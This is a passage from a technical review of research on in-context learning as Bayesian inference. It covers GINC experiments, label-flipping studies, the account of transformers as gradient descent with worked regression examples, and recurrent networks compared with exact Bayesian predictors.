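|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
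| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

When the training documents all came from one concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed after training on documents with random transitions, even though these contained every possible pair of adjacent tokens. In-context learning in this setting therefore required a mixture of concepts in training. The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if they could only select among concepts they had seen.

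Xie and colleagues scored the networks against the best answer for someone who already knows the concept. The posterior predictive has to infer the concept, so these accuracies do not measure how far the networks are from Bayesian prediction. In the table, the LSTM and the 12-layer transformer had almost the same loss on documents, but their accuracies on prompts differed by nearly 15 points, so a good fit to documents does not guarantee good answers to prompts. This is consistent with the log-loss identity, because prompts are so improbable as documents that errors on them barely affect the training loss.

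Rearranging the same four examples also changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the Bayesian account for examples whose order carries no information, and treats order effects in real transformers as deviations from the ideal predictor. Order effects then don't count against the ideal itself, but whether a network approximates it depends on how large the deviations are. In GINC, even the exact Bayesian predictor would be somewhat sensitive to order, because the entity in the last example is a clue to the next entity, so the changes in accuracy don't directly measure how far the transformer departs from Bayesian prediction.

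### Real text and imperfect models

Tasks in real text are less cleanly separated than in GINC. A GINC document keeps one concept for 10,240 tokens, while a real document may contain quotations and digressions or change genre, and its subject overlaps with those of other documents. Xie and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into semantics and syntax. A model could then handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as applying a familiar operation like copying or reordering to new content. Later researchers relaxed the assumptions in other ways.

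Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, replaced hidden Markov models with a broader class, in which a hidden concept governs how answers depend on questions and the relation may change from one example to the next. They also objected that assuming a perfect fit hides the connection between pretraining and in-context learning. In their analysis, a perfectly trained model performs Bayesian model averaging, which is another name for computing the posterior predictive. For a transformer trained on finite data, they bound the average distance from the posterior predictive by the sum of two errors:

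- The approximation error remains even with the best possible weights. Under smoothness conditions, it shrinks exponentially in a power of the network's depth.
- The generalisation error comes from having limited data. It falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pretraining tokens.

Call the total pretraining error $\Delta$. With $T$ examples in the prompt, the model's average loss exceeds that of a predictor told the true concept by at most a constant times

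$$\frac{\beta}{T}+\kappa\,b\,\Delta.$$

The first term is the error from having to infer the concept, and $\beta$ is larger for concepts that are rare under the prior. In the second term, $b$ is another factor in the bound, and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how many times more common any prompt is in use than in the pretraining data. Unnatural prompts therefore make $\kappa$ large. If some prompt is a million times more common in use, $\kappa$ is at least a million, and the bound is informative only when the pretraining error is very small.

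Zhang and colleagues also derive a variant of attention that exactly computes the Bayesian mean prediction when answers are a linear function of known features plus Gaussian noise. Under further assumptions, this variant matches ordinary attention, up to a constant, as the number of examples goes to infinity. Ordinary attention can therefore represent such a calculation in that limit, but the result does not show that training produces it.

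### Which tasks a prompt can reach

Genewein and colleagues argued that a prompt can adapt a Bayesian coin predictor to one coin but not to an even mixture of two. They also worked out that a long enough prompt can adapt an ideal predictor to any single task that its prior includes. Six flips are too few for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. After one head and five tails, for example, a predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.25 and is still uncertain about the coin's bias. Genewein and colleagues tried every six-flip prompt on their trained networks, and none produced optimal predictions for that coin.

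Some prompts can leave a Bayesian predictor with a mixture of concepts. For example, a predictor that starts with even odds between coin biases of 1/3 and 2/3 returns to even odds after any prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails.

A prompt also cannot make a network perform a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in its prior. A network trained on uniformly drawn coin biases can handle a bias it never saw in training, so that kind of novelty does not count. The GINC networks' failure on new concepts does seem to be an example of this limit. Genewein and colleagues also consider an ideal predictor whose prior covers every computable process. Prompts could bring it arbitrarily close to any computable target, though they might have to be very long. Knowing what prompts cannot do therefore requires knowing the prior, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that for large language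 models it may be hard to say which tasks are new in this sense.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

The language model experiments below date from 2022 to 2024. Several generations of newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used the concept hypothesis to choose better prompt examples. They considered the hidden Markov assumption too restrictive for natural language and assumed only that either the concept and the input determine the label, or the concept and the label determine the input. They proved that in-context classification matches a classifier that is given the task only when the posterior puts all its weight on the right concept. The best examples should therefore be those that identify the concept most clearly.

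To find such examples, they added ten new tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They froze the model and tuned only the vectors for these tokens, so that placing the tokens before an input helped the model give the right label. The tuned tokens stand in for the concept. They then showed the model each of 100 candidate examples separately and kept the four after which it gave the concept tokens the highest probability.

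The chosen examples improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% relative to random ones across eight text-classification datasets and eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with random vocabulary tokens in place of the tuned ones. On 200 school mathematics problems, examples chosen with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 76.5% to 81.2%. Choosing examples that resembled the question gave 78.1%.

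Tuned vectors alone would be weak evidence that a model contains a concept, because Genewein and colleagues could tune such vectors to make even an untrained transformer predict coin flips almost optimally. But Wang and colleagues used the vectors only to select ordinary examples, which then helped other models. This is good evidence that some examples identify a task better than others, and that to some extent the same examples work well for different models. It doesn't show that the models combine evidence by Bayes' rule, since clear examples would help almost any learner.

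Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the shape of the learning curve instead. Suppose that a prompt repeats equally informative examples of one task, that task $m$ has prior probability $\rho_m$, and that it gives each example probability $P_m$. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian predictor gives the next one probability

$$\frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}.$$

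For instance, suppose the right task has prior probability 0.01 and gives each example probability 0.9, while the only other task gives it 0.3. The predicted probability of the next example starts at 0.31 and rises to 0.57 after four examples and 0.89 after eight. Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ by a fitted constant $K$, because examples differ in how informative they are. This makes the test more lenient, since $K$ can also compensate for a model's tendency to update too much or too little.

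They first fitted the Bayesian formula and three formulas with no Bayesian motivation to curves from transformers trained on GINC. All four fitted complete curves about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest relative error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 and 0.114 for the other two. The fitted priors were also roughly uniform, like the true prior over concepts.

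On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula's advantage disappeared. Its average error on complete curves was 0.163, while the formulas compared ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

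### Random and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones often had little effect, although wrong labels ought to mislead a model that infers the task from examples. The researchers tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. For nearly all models, performance fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

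Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but by at most 2 when it predicted the text from the label.

This pattern partly supports concept inference. In Xie and colleagues' theorem, every token of an example is evidence about the concept, so a film review and the word "positive" can indicate sentiment classification even if the label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that wrong labels become harmless as examples accumulate, provided that each example favours the right concept by more than changing one label can distort the evidence.

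Explaining this result as Bayesian prediction also requires strong assumptions about the prior. Suppose a task has two labels and the usual concept gives the correct one 95% of the time. If 16 labels are chosen at random, about eight will be wrong. With eight wrong, the labels are about 590,000 times more probable if they are unrelated to the text than if they follow the usual concept. A Bayesian predictor would keep using the usual concept only if its prior made unrelated labels extremely unlikely or allowed for many more labelling errors.

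Results with consistently wrong labels are harder to explain. Sixteen wrong labels favour a reversed task over the original by about $3\times10^{20}$ to one, if both tasks have 5% label errors. Yet in three of the four settings that Min and colleagues highlight, prompts with only wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct examples. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, performance dropped by nearly 10%. Either the models gave reversed tasks almost no prior probability, or they made little use of the link between text and label.

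In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels would lose accuracy. In many model families, the large models lost accuracy but the small ones did not. On SUBJ, one of the datasets, models of every size lost accuracy, for reasons that remained unclear.

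Later tests also found that labels matter. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same effect of size with 16 examples per prompt, in models with and without instruction tuning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), whose tests include LLaMA and Falcon models, reports that reversing the labels usually made performance significantly worse wherever a model had beaten guessing with the normal labels. Wang and colleagues also report that Min and colleagues' conclusion about labels is not entirely accurate.

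Some of the disagreement comes from the type of label error. Random labels in a two-label task are right about half the time, so they give no consistent support to a reversed task, whereas fully reversed labels do. A Bayesian can explain the effect of model size by saying that larger models give unusual tasks more prior probability or extract more evidence from each label. But the same account could have explained the opposite result with a different prior, so tests that need no prior, such as Falck and colleagues' martingale test, are stricter tests of it.

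## The argument that transformers run a different learning algorithm

Some researchers explain in-context learning without mentioning a prior. They propose that a transformer's layers run a standard statistical procedure, such as least squares or gradient descent, on the examples in the prompt. Nearly all their evidence comes from small transformers trained on regression problems. Each prompt lists inputs and their outputs under an unknown function, then gives a new input, and the transformer must predict its output.

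The argument started from the observation in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) that a transformer trained on random linear functions of 20 variables predicted about as well as least squares. Least squares picks the linear function with the smallest total squared error on the examples. After 20 noiseless examples, least squares has no error, and the transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02. After 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006.

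### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent approaches the least-squares fit by starting from a guess and repeatedly changing it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this proposal, it adjusts a small model that exists only in the network's internal activity, and the network's weights stay fixed.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can take one such step. Consider the model $y=wx$ with one input variable and $N$ examples. The error is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)^2$. One step from $w=0$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i x_iy_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

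$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i\,x_q.$$

Linear attention leaves out the exponentials and the division in standard attention. Its output is the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by the product of its key and the query. If the key is $x_i$, the query is $x_q$ and the value is $\frac{\eta}{N}y_i$, this sum is exactly the prediction above. The layer can also subtract the new prediction $wx_i$ from each example's stored output. The next layer then works on the remaining errors, which amounts to a second gradient step, and each later layer can add another step in the same way.

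To see whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on noiseless functions of ten variables, with ten examples per prompt. One trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The trained and constructed layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

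Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the error. The account fitted standard softmax attention less well, because a single softmax layer could not match even one gradient step. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step. Its first layer seemed to copy each output next to its input, much as induction heads copy tokens.

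### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

Suppose the slope $w$ has the prior $N(0,1)$ and each output is $wx$ plus normal noise with variance $s^2$. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

$$-\frac{w^2}{2}-\frac{\sum(y-wx)^2}{2s^2}.$$

It is highest at

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+s^2}.$$

The posterior is normal, so this peak is also its mean. The same slope minimises $\sum(y-wx)^2+s^2w^2$, the squared error plus a penalty on large slopes. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and many use it without any prior in mind. Least squares omits the penalty and gives the slope $\sum xy/\sum x^2$.

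Take the examples $(1,2)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with $s^2=1$. Both $\sum x^2$ and $\sum xy$ equal 3. If inputs come from a standard normal distribution and every prompt has three examples, the best learning rate for a single gradient step is 0.5.

| Method | Slope | Prediction at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 2 |
| One gradient step | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two gradient steps | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Three gradient steps | 0.875 | 1.75 |
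| Posterior mean (ridge) | 0.75 | 1.5 |

More steps bring the slope closer to the least-squares answer. Stopping early keeps the slope small, as the ridge penalty does. On these data, two steps happen to give exactly the posterior mean.

A single step does not give the posterior mean because training fixes the learning rate before the model sees the prompt. The best single step divides $\sum xy$ by $N+2+s^2$, while the posterior mean divides it by $\sum x^2+s^2$. The two estimates can differ a lot in short prompts, but they nearly agree in long ones, where $\sum x^2$ is usually within a small percentage of $N$.

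Training on squared error pushes a network as close to the posterior mean as its architecture allows. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) cites later proofs that the best single linear attention layer for linear regression performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient. This suggests a Bayesian reading of the single-layer result, in which the gradient step is the best approximation to the posterior mean that one such layer can compute.

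Larger networks come closer to Bayesian prediction. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on functions of eight variables and varied both the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$ of the weights. The posterior mean for this problem is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. In every setting, this was the ridge penalty that best fit the network's predictions.

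Without noise, the large networks' predictions followed least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and the networks' predictions matched the one with the smallest weights. The posterior mean also approaches this function as the noise goes to zero.

On the noiseless problems, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and only those with eight or more layers matched least squares. Since there was no noise, least squares was the Bayesian answer, so the networks that resembled ridge regression were shrinking their weights too much. This could be because they had too few layers to finish an iterative calculation, just as taking only two gradient steps has a similar effect to a ridge penalty in the table.

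### The function and the algorithm

A function specifies an output for every input, and many algorithms can compute the same function. In the example, the ridge formula gives the posterior mean of 0.75 directly from the sums. Gradient descent on the penalised error gives 0.5, then 0.667, then 0.722, and converges to the same value.

The claim that a network's outputs match the posterior predictive is about the function it computes, while the claim that its layers perform gradient steps is about the algorithm it uses. Both can be true of the same network, because gradient descent can produce the Bayesian answer. They conflict only if the gradient steps lead to different predictions, or if the Bayesian claim is that the network represents a whole posterior internally.

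Akyürek and colleagues searched their transformers' internal activity for quantities that regression algorithms use. Small networks trained to read that activity could recover the counterpart of $\sum xy$ around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This order fits gradient descent and the direct formula equally well, so it doesn't show which algorithm the transformers used.

Agreement on the mean also leaves most of the Bayesian claim untested. These networks were trained on squared error to output a single number, so their predictions included no measure of uncertainty.

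### Choosing a procedure or averaging over several

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, argued that one transformer could contain several procedures and choose between them for each prompt. They proved that $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ gradient steps for many kinds of loss, and used this result to build other methods, including ridge and logistic regression. A transformer could choose by testing the prompt, for example using logistic regression if every output is 0 or 1 and least squares otherwise. It could also choose by validation, fitting several candidates to some of the examples and keeping whichever best predicts the rest.

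Bai and colleagues' main application is a regression problem with $K$ possible noise levels. The exact Bayesian prediction is a weighted average of $K$ ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data in a complicated way. Their transformer uses validation instead of computing these weights. They proved that, for large enough problems, the expected squared difference between its prediction and the Bayesian prediction is at most a constant times $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$.

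The difference is easier to see in a short prompt. Suppose the noise variance in the three-example problem is either 1 or 4, with equal probability. The posterior mean of the slope is $3/4$ if the variance is 1 and $3/7$ if it is 4. The three outputs are about 2.1 times as probable under a variance of 1, so the posterior weights are 0.68 and 0.32, and the weighted average of the two slopes is 0.65.

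Validation fits both ridge regressions to two examples and tests them on the third:

| Held-out example | Selected noise variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ | 1 | 0.33 |
| $(-1,0)$ | 4 | 0.50 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0.67 |

If an example's position determines whether it is held out, reordering the examples changes the prediction. The Bayesian average stays at 0.65 in any order and uses every example both to fit the slopes and to compare the noise levels.

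Bai and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-style transformer on functions of 20 variables with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. The network nearly matched the ridge regression designed for each noise level, and across both levels it outperformed ridge regression with any single penalty. They concluded that the network must be selecting an algorithm to some extent. But a Bayesian average would behave the same way once the examples had revealed the noise level, and the experiment did not examine whether the network split its examples. A better test would use prompts too short to reveal the noise level clearly.

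The same contrast arises when the structure of the function is uncertain. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) considers linear functions that use either all or half of the input variables. The Bayesian prediction averages the least-squares fits for these two families, weighting each fit by the posterior probability of its family.

### Spread and non-Gaussian priors

In the original example, with $s^2=1$, the posterior for the slope has mean 0.75 and variance $1/4$. The predictive variance at a new input $x$ is therefore $1+x^2/4$, which is 2 at $x=2$. A predictor that used the posterior mean as the slope but ignored the uncertainty in it would give the correct predictive mean at $x=2$ but a variance of 1, and its expected log loss there would be 0.22 bits too high.

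A test of spread can therefore rule out predictors that ignore uncertainty about the slope. It can't rule out gradient descent in general, because Kang and colleagues show that similar iterations can compute the variance too. The data reduce the variance by an amount equal to the prediction of a second ridge regression, which uses the same inputs but artificial outputs. At $x=2$, the artificial outputs are twice the inputs, or 2, −2 and 2. The ridge slope is $6/4=1.5$, and its prediction at $x=2$ is 3. Without any data, the predictive variance is $2^2+1=5$, and subtracting 3 leaves 2, as before.

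In Kang and colleagues' construction, attention layers run both regressions in parallel, and the final stage converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a series of bins. The error from the iterations shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The construction is meant to explain prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on simulated datasets to output a posterior predictive. In networks with 2 to 32 layers, the distance from the exact posterior predictive fell as layers and bins were added. Kang and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't show ordinary training finds this solution.

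With a non-Gaussian prior, even the Bayesian posterior mean differs from the ridge regression estimate. Suppose the slope is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. The posterior mean is then $\tanh(\sum xy/s^2)$, which is 0.995 for the three examples. Doubling all the outputs doubles the ridge slope from 0.75 to 1.5, but the posterior mean can never exceed 1. A later section covers experiments by Raventós and colleagues that use finite sets of regression tasks to exploit this kind of difference. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) reports that transformers trained on a tree-shaped prior learn a layer-by-layer search that goes beyond preconditioned gradient descent.

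### Revisions to the gradient-descent account

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers converge too quickly for gradient descent. They proposed iterative Newton's method, which finds the inverse of $\sum x^2$ (or of the corresponding matrix) by repeatedly improving an estimate $m$:

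$$m \leftarrow m\,\Big(2-m\sum x^2\Big).$$

In the three-example problem, Newton's method starting from $m=1/6$ gives slope estimates of 0.5, 0.75, 0.938 and 0.996, squaring the remaining error at each step. Gradient descent only halves the error at each step, giving 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.938. Fu and colleagues found that predictions from successive transformer layers matched those of Newton's method, with each middle layer corresponding to about three iterations. Gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, but their transformers also handled such inputs.

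This is evidence against plain gradient descent, but it is consistent with the broader idea that transformers run an iterative algorithm. Recent work, such as *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), extends that idea to other problems. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that much of the theory concerns simplified architectures and may not carry over to standard transformers.

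*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) aims to show that a trained linear attention model uses a particular construction for least squares, but the model was trained to output least-squares predictions. The study can therefore help explain how a network computes least squares, but not whether training on ordinary prediction would lead it to least squares or to the posterior mean.

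*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the distribution of prompts changed, and their behaviour depended on statistical features of the training data. A least-squares algorithm would still fit the new examples, and the exact posterior mean would also handle unfamiliar inputs if the prior over functions stayed the same. These failures are evidence that the networks did not learn either method for all prompts, though they could still closely match one on typical prompts.

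Kang and colleagues found a failure that the iterative account specifically predicts. If attention adds up the $N$ examples without normalising, the largest learning rate that avoids divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. A rate suited to the training prompts should therefore be too large for much longer prompts and needlessly small for much shorter ones. They trained networks on prompts of 64 to 128 examples. Without normalisation, the error rose sharply outside that range, while networks with normalised attention stayed accurate. An exact Bayesian predictor would not fail this way, so the pattern is evidence about which algorithm the networks run.

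### What would refute each account

The gradient-descent account is wrong about a network if the predictions at its intermediate layers don't follow the steps of the proposed algorithm, even if the final prediction is perfect. By this standard, Fu and colleagues' results refute plain gradient descent for the transformers they studied. A defender can switch to GD++ or Newton's method, but the account rules out little if it allows any iterative method. A proper test has to specify the update rule and the number of steps per layer in advance.

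The claim about Bayesian outputs doesn't predict what individual layers compute. With a known prior, the claim would fail if large, well-trained networks kept giving the least-squares answer to noisy data, or kept choosing one noise level when the posterior was divided between two. It would also fail if a network that outputs a full distribution ignored uncertainty about the slope. Akyürek and colleagues' experiments with noise could have revealed the first failure, but the networks gave the Bayesian answer. Errors in very shallow networks are weaker evidence against the claim, because those networks may be unable to compute the posterior mean. That explanation would not hold if the errors remained as the networks grew and trained for longer.

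Neither test applies directly to pretrained language models, because both the prior and the error that the layers might reduce are unknown. Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that similar mechanisms produce in-context learning in language models, but expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of it.

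## Recurrent networks measured against exact Bayesian predictors

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared recurrent networks with exact Bayesian predictors to test Ortega and colleagues' claims that trained networks make Bayesian predictions and that their memory works like a state machine that keeps counts.

### Fourteen tasks with known answers

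In the ten prediction tasks, the network predicted 20 independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter. Three tasks used coins with different priors over the bias, three used three-sided dice, two used normal distributions with an unknown mean, and two used exponential distributions with an unknown rate. In all ten, two or three numbers summarise everything in the data that matters for prediction.

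The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payouts. A Bayesian player weighs the reward it expects from a pull against what it would learn about the lever. The best strategy is hard to compute directly, but for these bandits a known method scores each lever, and pulling the lever with the higher score is optimal.

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs with 32 memory units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandit tasks. To estimate how far the networks were from the Bayesian predictor, they summed the KL divergence between the Bayesian and network predictions over the 20 steps of each episode and averaged the total over 500 episodes. For the bandit tasks they compared total rewards, because optimal players can make different choices. For example, two levers with the same prior are equally good on the first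 pull.

The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictors and players. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights. The networks behaved differently early in training, but all converged on the Bayesian solution. They also still worked when run for 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training.

### Can the network and the Bayesian predictor simulate each other?

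To compare the internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second machine into a state of the first, so that the two stay in step on every input and give the same outputs. Neural networks have continuous states, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation:

1. They fed the same episodes to the network and the Bayesian machine and recorded both states after each step. For a coin, the Bayesian state is a pair of counts, while the LSTM's state is 64 numbers.
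2. They reduced the LSTM's state to the few directions in which it varied most, keeping as many directions as the Bayesian state has numbers.
3. They trained a small separate network to translate the reduced LSTM state into the Bayesian state.
4. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the true Bayesian states. They also started the Bayesian machine from each translated state and compared its output with the LSTM's.

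They then translated Bayesian states into LSTM states, placed the results in the LSTM and compared its outputs with the Bayesian ones.

Translating LSTM states into Bayesian states gave small errors in both states and outputs, but translating Bayesian states into LSTM states sometimes produced the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because an LSTM may end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which give the same counts. Both states can be mapped to those counts, but the counts can only be mapped back to a single point. The point with the smallest average error may be a state that the LSTM never reaches by itself.

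The method may also have caused some of the errors. When the researchers placed a translated state in the LSTM, they set the directions they had dropped to their average values. The directions they kept accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states, but the predictions may have depended on the ones they dropped.

A more serious problem is that untrained networks often scored about as well on state similarity as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network tends to send each input history to a different state. The state then holds a scrambled record of the whole history, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from it. Low state error therefore doesn't show that the network learned to count during training.

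Matching outputs also add little evidence when LSTM states are translated into Bayesian states. If the translator recovers the right counts, the Bayesian machine gives the Bayesian prediction. A well-trained LSTM gives nearly the same prediction, so the outputs must agree regardless of how the LSTM computes its own. Placing translated states in the LSTM is a better test because it changes the LSTM's memory and checks the effect on its predictions, but the failures occurred in this test. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the two machines are approximately equivalent in structure. Their results are strong evidence that the outputs are Bayesian, but much weaker evidence that the LSTM's memory works like the Bayesian machine's.

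### Coins that change without warning

In these tasks the network's memory was reset before each episode, so it never had to infer when a new coin began. In a 2023 study, Genewein and colleagues used sources that flip one coin for a while and then switch to another without any signal. The predictor has to infer both when the coin changed and the bias of the current coin.

Partition tree weighting, one of the Bayesian references, assumes that the coin changes halfway through the sequence with probability 1/2. If it does, each half has a 1/2 probability of another change at its own midpoint, and so on. The prior over each coin's bias slightly favours extreme values, so after $h$ heads in $n$ flips of one coin, the probability that its next flip is heads is $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$.

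Suppose that a sequence has four flips and the first two are heads. If the coin doesn't change at the midpoint, those two heads had probability 3/8, and the next flip is heads with probability 5/6. If it does change there, the first two heads had probability 5/16, slightly less because the first half might contain another change. The new coin then gives heads with probability 1/2. The posterior odds are 6 to 5 against a change, and the prediction is

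$$\tfrac{6}{11}\times\tfrac56+\tfrac{5}{11}\times\tfrac12\approx0.68.$$

A predictor that assumed a single coin would predict 0.83. Long sequences have an enormous number of possible patterns of change, but the algorithm can add them up efficiently because it repeats the same calculation for each half.

Another reference predictor, LIN, allows the coin to change after any flip. Under its prior, a coin is replaced with probability $1/(2m)$ after its $m$-th flip, so a coin that has lasted a long time will probably last longer.

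Genewein and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack memory, and transformers, each from ten random starts. They tested the networks on 10,000 sequences of 256 flips. On data from the partition-tree prior, the best run of every design was near-optimal, although the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error. Some designs trained less reliably than others. On data from the LIN prior, every run of every design matched the reference almost exactly. When the coin changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and predicted as well as a predictor that was given the times of the changes.

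The networks also applied their training priors to sequences with other patterns of change. When the lengths of the stretches were uniformly random, networks trained on LIN data performed much like the LIN algorithm. Networks trained on partition-tree data did slightly better than the partition-tree algorithm, which is not optimal for such sequences, and the networks that had matched it most closely in training tended to improve on it least. Networks trained directly on uniformly random lengths outperformed LIN, but no exact Bayesian algorithm is known for that case, so their distance from the optimum could not be measured.

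Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, and all of them got worse on sequences longer than those in training. LSTMs, with or without a stack, held up best. Part of the decline comes from the reference, whose prior changes with sequence length. In a sequence of 512 flips, the partition-tree prior makes a change most likely after flip 256, where every training sequence ended. The networks gave too little probability to a change there, and when none occurred, all of them except the transformer predicted that step better than the reference. In one sequence of 512 flips without any change, the LSTM's losses were largest around flips 128 and 384. In training, a change was most likely at flip 128, and flip 384 comes 128 flips after the training sequences ended.

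### Contexts of unknown length

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sources in which each symbol depends on the ones before it. For example, a source might draw the next symbol with one biased coin after a 0, a second after 01 and a third after 11. The predictor is not given the biases or told how many preceding symbols matter. They generated each source by starting with a single coin for all contexts and, with probability 1/2, replacing it with separate branches for a preceding 0 and a preceding 1. Each branch could split again in the same way, up to 24 symbols back.

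The exact Bayesian predictor for these sources is context-tree weighting. For each context $s$, it computes

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,K_s+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}.$$

Here $K_s$ is the probability of the symbols that followed $s$ if a single coin produced them all, and $P_{0s}$ and $P_{1s}$ are the corresponding results for the two longer contexts. The calculation resembles partition tree weighting, but it splits the data by context instead of by time.

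The largest transformer, with six layers, matched this predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, and the largest LSTM, with three layers of 128 units, came close. Simple recurrent networks and those with an added tape memory did worst. Half of the sources drawn from this prior amount to flips of a single coin, and only about 30% depend on more than the previous two symbols, so the average score depends heavily on easy cases. When Grau-Moya and colleagues broke the results down, the networks did about equally well on shallow and deep trees but had trouble with medium-length contexts.

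### Random programs and Solomonoff induction

Grau-Moya and colleagues also asked how far this approach could go. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction in which the latent tasks are all possible computer programs, and a program of $L$ bits has prior weight $2^{-L}$. This predictor learns to predict any computable source, and the length of the shortest program for that source limits its total error. No computer can run it exactly, partly because some programs run forever.

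The researchers therefore generated training data from random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They proved that a network would converge to Solomonoff induction if these limits grew without bound and the network had unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training. They call the assumptions about capacity and training unrealistic.

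The exact Bayesian prediction took too much computation even with the limits in place, so the experiment compared the networks with an upper bound on the Bayesian loss. The bound came from the length of the program that generated each output, after redundant instructions were removed. Each remaining instruction adds $\log_2 7\approx2.8$ bits, so a program of 20 instructions gives a bound of 56 bits. Every network had a lower loss than this bound.

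That doesn't show how close the networks came to the Bayesian predictor. The exact calculation adds up the weights of all programs that produce the same output, so its loss could be far below the bound. Also, only about one program in 5,000 produced an irregular pattern, so a network could do well on most sequences by learning to continue repetitions.

Networks trained on program outputs improved somewhat on other tasks. Transformers gained a little accuracy on algorithmic problems such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs transferred best to the sources with variable contexts. This suggests that the networks learned some generally useful patterns, but Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

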